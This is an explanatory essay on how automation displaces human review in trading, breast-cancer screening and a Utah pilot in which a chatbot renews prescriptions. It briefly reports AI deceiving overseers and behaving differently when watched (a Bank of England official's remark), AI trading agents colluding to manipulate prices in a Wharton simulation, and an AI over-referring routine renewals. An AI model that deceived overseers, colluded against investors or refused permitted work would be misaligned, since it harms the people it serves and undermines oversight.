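| Pauses in trading | Firms paused their own programs, and the futures exchange built a five-second halt | From June 2010, American exchanges had to pause a large company's shares after a 10% move in five minutes. Price bands replaced this from 2013 |
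| Off switch | Firms could build one if they wanted to | Since 2018, European Union rules require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once |
| Live monitoring | Firms decided who watched, and how closely | Since 2018, the same European rules require monitoring in real time |

The Flash Crash gave regulators a reason to impose pauses across the market, because a firm that stops trading protects itself and leaves the remaining firms with fewer buyers. No firm could fix that alone. (American markets already had rules for halting all share trading, written after the 1987 crash, but the fall didn't reach the threshold.)

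The SEC proposed the limits on brokers' orders in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted them that November. They were in force when Knight lost $460 million, and Knight became the first firm the SEC punished for breaking them, with a $12 million penalty. Knight had left its own limit disconnected, despite the legal requirement and its strong financial reason to avoid such a loss, so mandated controls can evidently be as ineffective as nominal review.

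After both failures, American regulators mostly required faster and more reliable automatic checks, rather than requiring a person to approve large or unusual orders. People got more responsibility for designing and certifying the controls, but they didn't go back to reviewing individual trades.

### What AI agents may do

An AI agent today is usually a system built on a language model that plans a series of steps and uses software tools to carry them out. An older trading program might use a formula to split a large order into small pieces, whereas an agent could read a company's accounts, conclude that the shares are overpriced and sell them.

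*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covered AI agents. It was the fourth survey on AI by the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how the country's financial firms behave. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, all or nearly all of them to support human decisions. Agents could act within preset rules at 46% of the firms and needed human approval only for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement.

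No more than 9% expected to use agents within the next year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

The survey's answers about agents don't cover the trading programs that replaced floor traders, which already execute orders without anyone's approval. The survey also counts firms rather than trades. The most common agents were for coding and office productivity, and a coding agent that edits a trading program could affect thousands of trades without executing any itself. A person may review the edit, but DIGIT reported that only around half of the firms monitored their AI systems continuously or reviewed them periodically.

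Some of the largest firms reportedly don't let AI decide trades on its own. The Financial Times named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater on 13 November 2026, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Goldman's share desk went from 600 traders to two, so the bank has no general objection to automated trading. It seems to trust software to carry out a decision within narrow rules, but not to make the decision.

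Some investment teams at the hedge fund Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do research independently, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. But Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas rather than generate them, and confines its agents to designated computer environments. A partner at Bridgewater said that keeping agents from exposing the firm to security and operational risks was still an unsolved problem. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to depend too much on AI output. If that happens, human approval of trades could become a formality without any change in policy.

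No British or American rule bars a firm from letting an AI agent choose its trades, so human review is voluntary here, though the law gives firms some reason to keep it. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that regulators would hold heads of trading responsible if their AI went wrong, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported.

Banks and brokers also restrict agents that work for their customers. The American broker Charles Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents that try to log in as customers, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Schwab plans to offer outside AI models a controlled connection that lets them read balances and research but not transfer money. JPMorgan and Citigroup have restrictions too, and the chief executive of Bank of America wants a person involved in authorising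 any transfer out of an account.

The banks' stated worries are security and who pays when an agent loses money, a question no American federal law fully settles. They may also have a financial motive. American current accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%, a difference of at least $320 a year on $10,000. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move customers' savings to the better rate automatically and deprive banks of cheap funds. The chief executive of Wells Fargo called the fear overblown, since customers can already switch online in minutes. But many don't, and a bank that requires a human click keeps some of the money that an agent would have moved. This gives the bank a reason to keep human approval even if it prevents no mistakes.

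### A delay before the same displacement

One reading of the survey is that trading decisions will go the same way as quoting, only later. Almost half of the firms already let agents act within preset rules, much as they once let simpler programs do. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA expects finance to move from services led by people towards services delegated to AI. In a separate global survey, about 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage, according to *An eye on AI in financial services* by the law firm Burges Salmon. Burges Salmon thinks most of these firms are probably financial technology companies.

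The 2% figure is little evidence against this, because displacement starts slowly in the model. If the figure is used as a rough stand-in for market share, firms without broadly autonomous agents hold 98% of the market. If the ratio of their share to that of other firms then fell at the rate estimated for the New York exchange, they would still hold about 97% after one year and 92% after three, and would drop below half only in the eighth year. In a survey of 105 firms, the first year's change would appear as one more firm with such agents.

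Traders told the trade publication Risk.net that agents were "a long way off" replacing them, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They could be right, but they have a stake in the question because agents could take their jobs.

A better objection is that the pressure that removed the market makers is weaker here. A fund that plans to hold a share for six months usually loses little by waiting ten minutes for a manager's approval, so an agent would have to win by choosing better shares or by costing less.

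Better choices take a long time to prove. Suppose a fund run by an agent earns two percentage points a year more than its rivals on average, but its yearly lead typically varies by ten points either way. The formula used for the market maker's trades then gives (2 × 10 ÷ 2)², or 100 years. An average lead of five points would take 16 years to prove, and a lead of ten points would take four. A slightly better agent could therefore go unrecognised for decades, while a much better one would be obvious within a few years. Investors might not wait for proof, since they can move their money easily and may follow last year's returns or choose the fund with lower fees.

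### Errors that spread across firms

The other reading is that firms will hold back permanently, because an agent's worst errors could be rare, very large and shared with other firms. Thousands of ordinary trades reveal little about such errors. An agent with a 5% chance of disastrous failure each year has about a 77% chance of avoiding one for its first five years, and rivals might well have copied the agent by then.

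Several things could make different firms' failures coincide. DIGIT reported that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms class as highly material, and that three companies account for 79% of those firms' reported cloud and computing relationships. Agents built on the same model might respond to the same news by selling the same shares. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee concluded in November 2026 that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent works as intended.

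Agents might also learn to manipulate prices together. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices have risen. According to 凤凰网, the programs in the Wharton simulation could do this without communicating, by responding repeatedly to each other's trades. It isn't known how often this would happen in real markets.

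These dangers are good reasons for caution, but they probably would not make firms keep human deciders voluntarily. A firm that makes a person approve its trades bears the whole cost of the delay and the salary, while the benefit of a calmer market goes mostly to everyone else. Competition would therefore tend to remove this kind of review even if every firm agreed that it made the market safer. A firm has a stronger private reason to guard against a failure like Knight's, which could destroy the firm. (Car lenders also had a mostly private reason to keep underwriters, since the bad loans would have been their own.) But a trading firm can guard against such a failure with position limits and an off switch, and still let the agent choose the trades.

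So any lasting limit will probably have to come from regulators, who don't seem to have human approval of every trade in mind. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that relying on a person to check everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic (Seers, 2026, for Reuters). She does want people to answer for the models, which she compared to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

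The Bank, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank are now studying whether AI agents would follow each other into a crash, and whether circuit breakers or emergency off switches could stop them. In one project, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. If regulators adopt such measures, firms' agents could be strictly limited and still trade without human approval.

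## Breast screening: replacing the second radiologist

Several breast screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark now have one radiologist read most scans instead of two, although they face almost no competition for patients. Speed gives them no reason to remove a reader either, because a scan, unlike a stock trade, can wait a day or two for a person without much harm.

### Why two people read each scan

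Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms, X-ray images that can show a breast cancer before anyone can feel it. About 2.1 million women in Britain have one each year, and fewer than 1% of the scans show signs of cancer, according to University of Cambridge figures that the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, may read hundreds of scans a week, and the rare abnormal one is easy to miss.

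European programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements. European guidelines recommend this double reading, and many programmes require it. Germany's programme requires two radiologists to read each scan independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains, so the second reading there is mandated review. Where double reading is only recommended, the second reading is voluntary. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each scan.

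AI can allow one radiologist, instead of two, to read most women's scans. The software scores each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In MASAI, the Swedish trial that tested this approach most thoroughly, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious spots, so it influenced where radiologists looked as well as how many of them read each scan.

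### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The cancer news site ecancer gives the counts for each group in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

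| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI group's radiologists did 44% less reading, averaging about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, so only around one scan in ten got a second reader. They still found 29% more cancers at screening and raised hardly any more false alarms.

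The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They show what the readers missed, and they tend to be aggressive. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They estimated a 12% fall, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI passed narrowly.

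The 12% reduction in interval cancers may have been due to chance, though several reports of the trial attributed it to AI. The groups differed by 11 interval cancers, and with numbers this small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. It is safer to conclude that removing most of the second readings, while giving the remaining readers AI, didn't make screening much worse at preventing missed cancers.

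The AI group also had more cancers overall, 420 against 355. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Part of the difference is probably cancers that radiologists missed in the group without AI and will find at a later screening. Some of the 65 extra cases may also be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a panel of experts thought a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. But a slow-growing invasive cancer could also fit that description.

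The share of cancers found at screening can't settle this, because finding a harmless cancer also raises it. But even if all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's share only to about 77%, still above the other group's 74%. The next screening rounds should provide better evidence.

MASAI reduced the number of readers and gave them AI support at the same time, so it can't isolate the second reader's contribution. ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm, came closer. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the scans of about 55,000 women, and the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, and all three found 269. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the three-reader arrangement, in which the AI could send a scan to a meeting of radiologists even if neither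 radiologist had flagged it.

The second radiologist was therefore still finding a few cancers that the other reader and the AI missed. A programme that buys AI can keep both readers and find more cancers, or drop one and save time. MASAI's design used most of the gain to save time and still found more cancers than before, which makes dropping a reader much easier to defend.

### Waiting for the cancers that readers missed

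If the software and the radiologist both miss a woman's cancer, she gets a normal result, and nobody learns of the mistake until she finds a lump or has her next screening. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the researchers had to follow each of them for two years. They published the interval-cancer result almost five years after the first woman joined.

The researchers had published the 44% fall in reading long before that, in 2023, along with an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. A health service that wanted to save radiologists' time could act on those figures at once, before anyone knew whether women in the AI group would have more cancers between screenings.

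Local managers would have trouble detecting a 12% change in interval cancers even if they waited. A programme that screens 20,000 women a year can expect about 35 interval cancers, and that number will typically vary by about six from year to year by chance. A 12% change is only four cancers. A trial would need about 300,000 women in each group to distinguish a real fall of that size from chance, by the same rough rule as for a trading program's profits.

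Britain has now started a trial on that scale, called EDITH, to test whether AI can replace one of the two people who read each scan (*UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, 2026). It began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. British women have routine screening every three years, so following them to their next appointment will take longer than it did in Sweden.

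Missed cancers are easier to identify later than wrongly refused loans. A lender may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, but most of the dangerous cancers that readers miss eventually make the woman ill, and a cancer registry can then link her diagnosis to the old scan.

### Who has cut a reader

Many Swedish regions had begun using AI in screening by the time the final results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In the same piece, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said that getting started required little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems.

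The region around Copenhagen began using AI in breast screening in November 2021, when the MASAI trial was still recruiting. One radiologist there reads the scans that the software rates as low-risk, and two read the rest. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen et al., 2024) compared women screened before and after the change. Radiologists did about a third less reading and found 17% more cancers per woman screened. Something else might have changed at the same time, though, and it was too early to conclude much about interval cancers.

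Germany has used AI differently. Its programme kept two radiologists even where they had AI support, as its rules require.

None of these programmes clears scans without a human reader. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reported that ScreenTrustCAD found AI alone could match two radiologists, but radiologists still met to decide which of the scans flagged by the AI needed follow-up. Only the scans it didn't flag would have gone without a human reader. Xinhua reported that at least one radiologist will read every scan in EDITH, and that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current system.

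The law also protects the last remaining reader more than the second. European radiation-protection rules make a doctor or other qualified health professional responsible for each medical X-ray, including the evaluation of the result, so a programme probably could not comply if nobody looked at the scan. There is no similar general requirement for a second reader, and a programme can often drop that reader by changing its own policy.

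ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* attributes the early changes mostly to a shortage of staff. This doesn't fit competitive displacement, because a Danish region that kept two readers would not have lost patients to the region next door. Imitation may have helped, especially since the software is easy to install, but a region that can't fill its posts has a reason to cut a reader whatever its neighbours do.

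Ireland's health service is exploring AI for breast screening because demand is rising and it lacks radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers usually take the X-rays, so software that reads them would do little to relieve that shortage.

### Radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Royal College of Radiologists reported in its 2024 census that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed,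 and expected the shortfall to reach 39% by 2029.

These figures cover all of radiology, and reading mammograms is a small part of it. If Britain adopted MASAI's system for all 2.1 million women it screens each year, it would avoid about 1.85 million readings. At 50 scans an hour, that would save 37,000 hours, or the work of about 22 radiologists reading full-time for a year. The saving would matter more to breast clinics than this suggests, because few radiologists specialise in breast imaging and they also do biopsies and see patients. But it would barely reduce a national shortage of well over a thousand radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* also warns that EDITH won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

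So programmes can drop one of the two human readings of most scans without putting any radiologists out of work, because the second readers have plenty of other work to do. This makes the change easier for doctors to accept than automation was for floor traders, many of whom had no other job to go to. It also means a hospital could employ more radiologists every year while each scan got less human attention.

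Demand could still fall if AI also took over reading CT and MRI scans, which makes up far more of a radiologist's work. The 2025 figures also predate the strongest current models. But they show that after a decade of confident predictions and a good deal of working software, AI had not yet reduced the number of radiologists hospitals wanted.

### Who saves the money and who takes the blame

Women in most European programmes pay nothing for screening, so any saving goes to the public body or insurer that funds it. The saving on reading is small. At an assumed £100 an hour, a radiologist who reads 50 scans an hour costs £2 per reading. MASAI's system avoids about 0.9 readings per woman, so it would save roughly £1.80 for each woman screened. Software that costs more than this per scan would save time but no money, unless finding cancers earlier made treatment cheaper. This also suggests that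 the shortage of readers mattered more than budgets.

How radiologists are paid can also affect whether they support replacing the second reader. Salaried radiologists who do fewer second readings have more time for other patients, while those paid per reading lose income and might therefore defend double reading.

In America, some of the money is going towards AI that supplements the human reader. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, offers women an extra AI analysis of their mammogram for about $40. A radiologist reads the scan whether or not the woman pays. Most American centres had only one reader per scan to begin with, so replacing that person would leave no human reader, and it is safer to sell the AI as an addition.

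Malpractice law gives hospitals another reason to keep a second radiologist. When two radiologists miss a cancer, they share the blame, and each can point out that a colleague saw nothing either. A single reader who overrules the software is more exposed to liability. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They sided with the patient more often if they learned that AI had caught it. A radiologist worried about this may recall every woman whose scan the software flags, which would make the human review increasingly nominal.

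If no person read the scan, the patient would have to sue the hospital or the software's maker. Suing the maker is becoming easier in the European Union, where a new directive treats software as a product and makes producers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Hospitals might find the software more attractive if its maker shares the liability, but makers might then insist that a radiologist check every result.

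### Do patients move to better hospitals?

Economists long assumed that competition works badly in medicine, because patients can't easily judge quality and insurance hides the price. Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, using records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. They compared how hospitals in the same local market handled heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, and hip and knee replacements.

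Better hospitals had more patients and grew faster. A hospital whose survival rate after heart attacks was one percentage point higher had about 17% more heart-attack patients than its local rivals, and the number grew by about 1.5 percentage points more over the next two years. The link between quality and size was stronger among patients transferred from another hospital, who had more choice, than among those who came in through an emergency department.

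Survival after heart attacks rose by 3.9 percentage points between 1996 and 2008, and Chandra and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the rise to patients shifting towards better hospitals. Medicine therefore has some competition, at least in the United States.

However, patients didn't avoid hospitals that used more resources to achieve the same survival rate, and if anything they favoured them. Insurance paid most of the bill, so patients had little reason to care about the cost. A car lender that cuts its costs can win borrowers by offering a lower rate, but a hospital that dismisses its second reader can't attract insured patients by being cheaper. To attract them, it has to be better or spend the savings on something they notice.

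Patients also didn't flock to hospitals with high satisfaction scores, which cover matters such as whether nurses communicated well. Many people say they want a human touch in medicine, but these patients didn't choose hospitals as though it mattered much. (The survey didn't ask about AI, and someone having a heart attack may have other priorities.)

An earlier version of the study allows a rough estimate of the speed. Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2013), in *Healthcare Exceptionalism?*, found that hospitals with 10% higher productivity in treating heart attacks had about 4% more patients five years later. Productivity here means survival for a given amount of resources. Suppose that hospitals which drop a human reviewer become 10% more productive than those which don't, and that patients respond at the same rate. The selection strength is then:

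s = ln(1.04) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.0078 a year

At that rate, human review's share of the market would take roughly 560 years (4.39 ÷ 0.0078) to fall from 90% to 10%, compared with about nine years at the New York Stock Exchange's rate.

The later study leads to a similar answer by a different route. If AI raised a hospital's heart-attack survival rate by one percentage point, and that made the hospital grow 1.5 percentage points faster over two years, the change would take nearly 600 years. An extraordinary five-point improvement in survival would shorten this to just under 120 years.

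These numbers illustrate how weak patient choice is, but they are not forecasts. They come from a correlation that may arise partly because hospitals that treat more patients get better through practice. They also concern emergencies and surgery among older Americans. Patient choice is probably even weaker in breast screening, because the examination feels the same to the woman whether one radiologist or two will read her scan.

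Imitation or a decision by those who pay could have an effect far sooner. American mammography has already changed this way once. In 2002 Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious spots on the scan. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. But Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied more than 600,000 mammograms and found that the software had made radiologists no more accurate.

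That software added a cost without replacing the radiologist. Its spread still shows how quickly a payment rule can bring a technology into hospitals that weren't losing patients for lack of it, even without good evidence that it worked. If an insurer began paying the same fee for a scan whether or not a second person had read it, hospitals could drop the second reader within a few years.

### Can the remaining reader still catch a mistake?

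When one radiologist reads a scan instead of two, much depends on how well that person reads it when the software is wrong. The most discussed evidence on whether doctors lose this kind of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can highlight adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the screen during the exam.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it in some procedures but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more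 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI or never use it, so something else that changed over those months could be responsible. The centres were much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies in all, which might have left less time for each patient. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Either the software didn't help these doctors, or their later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, some of the apparent loss of skill isn't real.

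Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to having help. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would harm patients just as much when the software failed.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points to a more immediate problem. In this laboratory study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had planted the errors, and radiologists might behave differently with real patients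 in a clinic. Still, the radiologists in the study trusted the software too much from the start, before they had time to lose any skill.

Double reading protects best against the software's wrong suggestions if the second person reads independently. Under MASAI's system, most scans have one reader, who can see the software's marks, so a wrong suggestion may mislead the only person who could correct it. MASAI's results suggest that this didn't happen often enough to outweigh the benefits. But its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, as ecancer notes, and had learned to read mammograms before they had AI help.

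Their successors won't have had that advantage. Radiologists learn partly by reading thousands of scans and finding out what a colleague saw in them, and a programme with 44% fewer readings offers less of that practice. If the software later got worse, perhaps after an update or on a new make of X-ray machine, the programme would need people who could notice. It couldn't train them quickly, just as the car lenders couldn't in the pandemic.

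A screening programme can at least measure whether its readers are losing their unaided skill. British screening staff already read test sets of difficult scans with known answers, through a scheme called PERFORMS. If EDITH's readers took those tests without AI before the trial and every year after, the NHS would learn how much skill they were losing well before the loss could show up as a rise in interval cancers.

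## Prescription renewals in Utah: an AI without a doctor

Breast screening programmes that adopted AI still have a person look at every scan. In a Utah pilot that began in December 2025, a chatbot made by the company Doctronic works out whether to renew a patient's prescription, and the state plans to let it do so without a doctor in most cases.

Americans with long-term conditions usually get a prescription that covers a fixed number of refills. When these run out, a licensed professional has to renew the prescription, even if the patient has taken the same pill for ten years. The law mandates this review, so no company could win customers by dropping it.

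### What the state waived

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive specific rules for companies testing AI, often called a regulatory sandbox. The office had already agreed to waive rules for a teenage mental-health app and a dental diagnosis tool, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Doctronic's prescription-renewal service went live in December 2025, Deseret News (2026) reported, and the state announced it on 6 January.

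The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the AI authorise prescription renewals. Although it is titled a draft, the office, the company and the state's licensing division all signed it in October 2025. In it, the division promises not to punish Doctronic for giving the AI work that the law reserves for licensed people. The agreement also relaxes some rules for remote care, including the duty to give patients a medical record.

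A doctor could normally face discipline for putting their name to prescriptions for patients they had never dealt with. In a less obvious clause, the division agreed not to enforce the rules against this when a Doctronic doctor relies on the AI and serves only as the named prescriber, which in effect makes nominal review lawful for these renewals.

The state left federal law alone, as it had to, and harmed patients can still sue.

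### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

A patient creates a free account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If it finds nothing wrong, the renewal can go to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise the case goes to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

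Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Techdatorom's *utah becomes first state to pilot ai for prescription renewals* (2026). A video visit with one of its doctors costs $39.

The agreement reduces the doctors' checks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
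| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state must also be satisfied that the AI is safe before each step. In phase three, reviewing a sample of cases is still mandatory, but a doctor's review of any one patient's case becomes optional. The checks may shrink sooner, because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in phase two.

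### What the first five months showed

The state published early results in May 2026. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal for 72 and sent 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that they thought 69% of the referrals were justified and 31% overcautious. Overall, the doctors and the AI agreed on about 85 requests in 100.

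The state also gave a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed cases the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the figure.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare noted that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between doctors is a reasonable standard for judgement calls, but two doctors who see the same incomplete file can agree and both be wrong.

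About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The best evidence on whether patients do better will therefore come after doctors have stopped checking each renewal in advance.

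### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment and that, without one, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and that the board's role was advisory. It said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. This was a good answer to worries about phase one, but it didn't address the later phases, when a doctor would no longer review every renewal.

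The state made some concessions afterwards. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list. Patients on some blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle defended the pilot by telling Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in America, and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles to getting a prescription, including cost. He called the drug list "very conservative" and hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs if the system proves safe.

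The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

### The federal regulator and the pilot's status

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The exemption for software that only advises a health professional is harder to claim when no professional makes the decision. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which a later administration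 could reverse.

In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot was still in phase one later that summer, and the planned reduction in human oversight had not yet happened in October, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). The agreement's twelve months ended in late October, so if the pilot is still running in December, it must be under the one extension the agreement allows. As far as is publicly known, no patient has yet received a renewal without a doctor's approval.

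This is slow for a phase meant to cover 250 patients. Either few people had used the service, or the state kept the full checks for longer than the agreement required. If few people had used it, patients were less eager to switch from their doctors than the $4 price would suggest.

### Who has followed

Other companies have followed Doctronic within Utah. According to Yesil, August AI is moving into refills for chronic diseases and Nolla Health into first prescriptions for acne. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state is also testing AI in physical therapy after childbirth and has brought in outside evaluators. The state asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

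The acne pilot goes beyond what the state allowed Doctronic, whose AI can't start a treatment. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, had warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. In Utah the scope has grown through a different company's application, so officials at least get to decide again.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and the law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona and Delaware among the states with active sandboxes. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. This doesn't mean chatbots are renewing prescriptions in those states. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services, which could make permanent what Utah has allowed only as an experiment.

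### Permission came before competition

The law required a licensed person for each renewal, so even a better or cheaper AI couldn't take business from doctors. Doctronic asked for an exemption, and the state granted one before any clinic had lost patients to AI. Competition can now begin, as it did in finance, where electronic markets took business from the New York Stock Exchange after regulators stopped making them wait for its trading floor.

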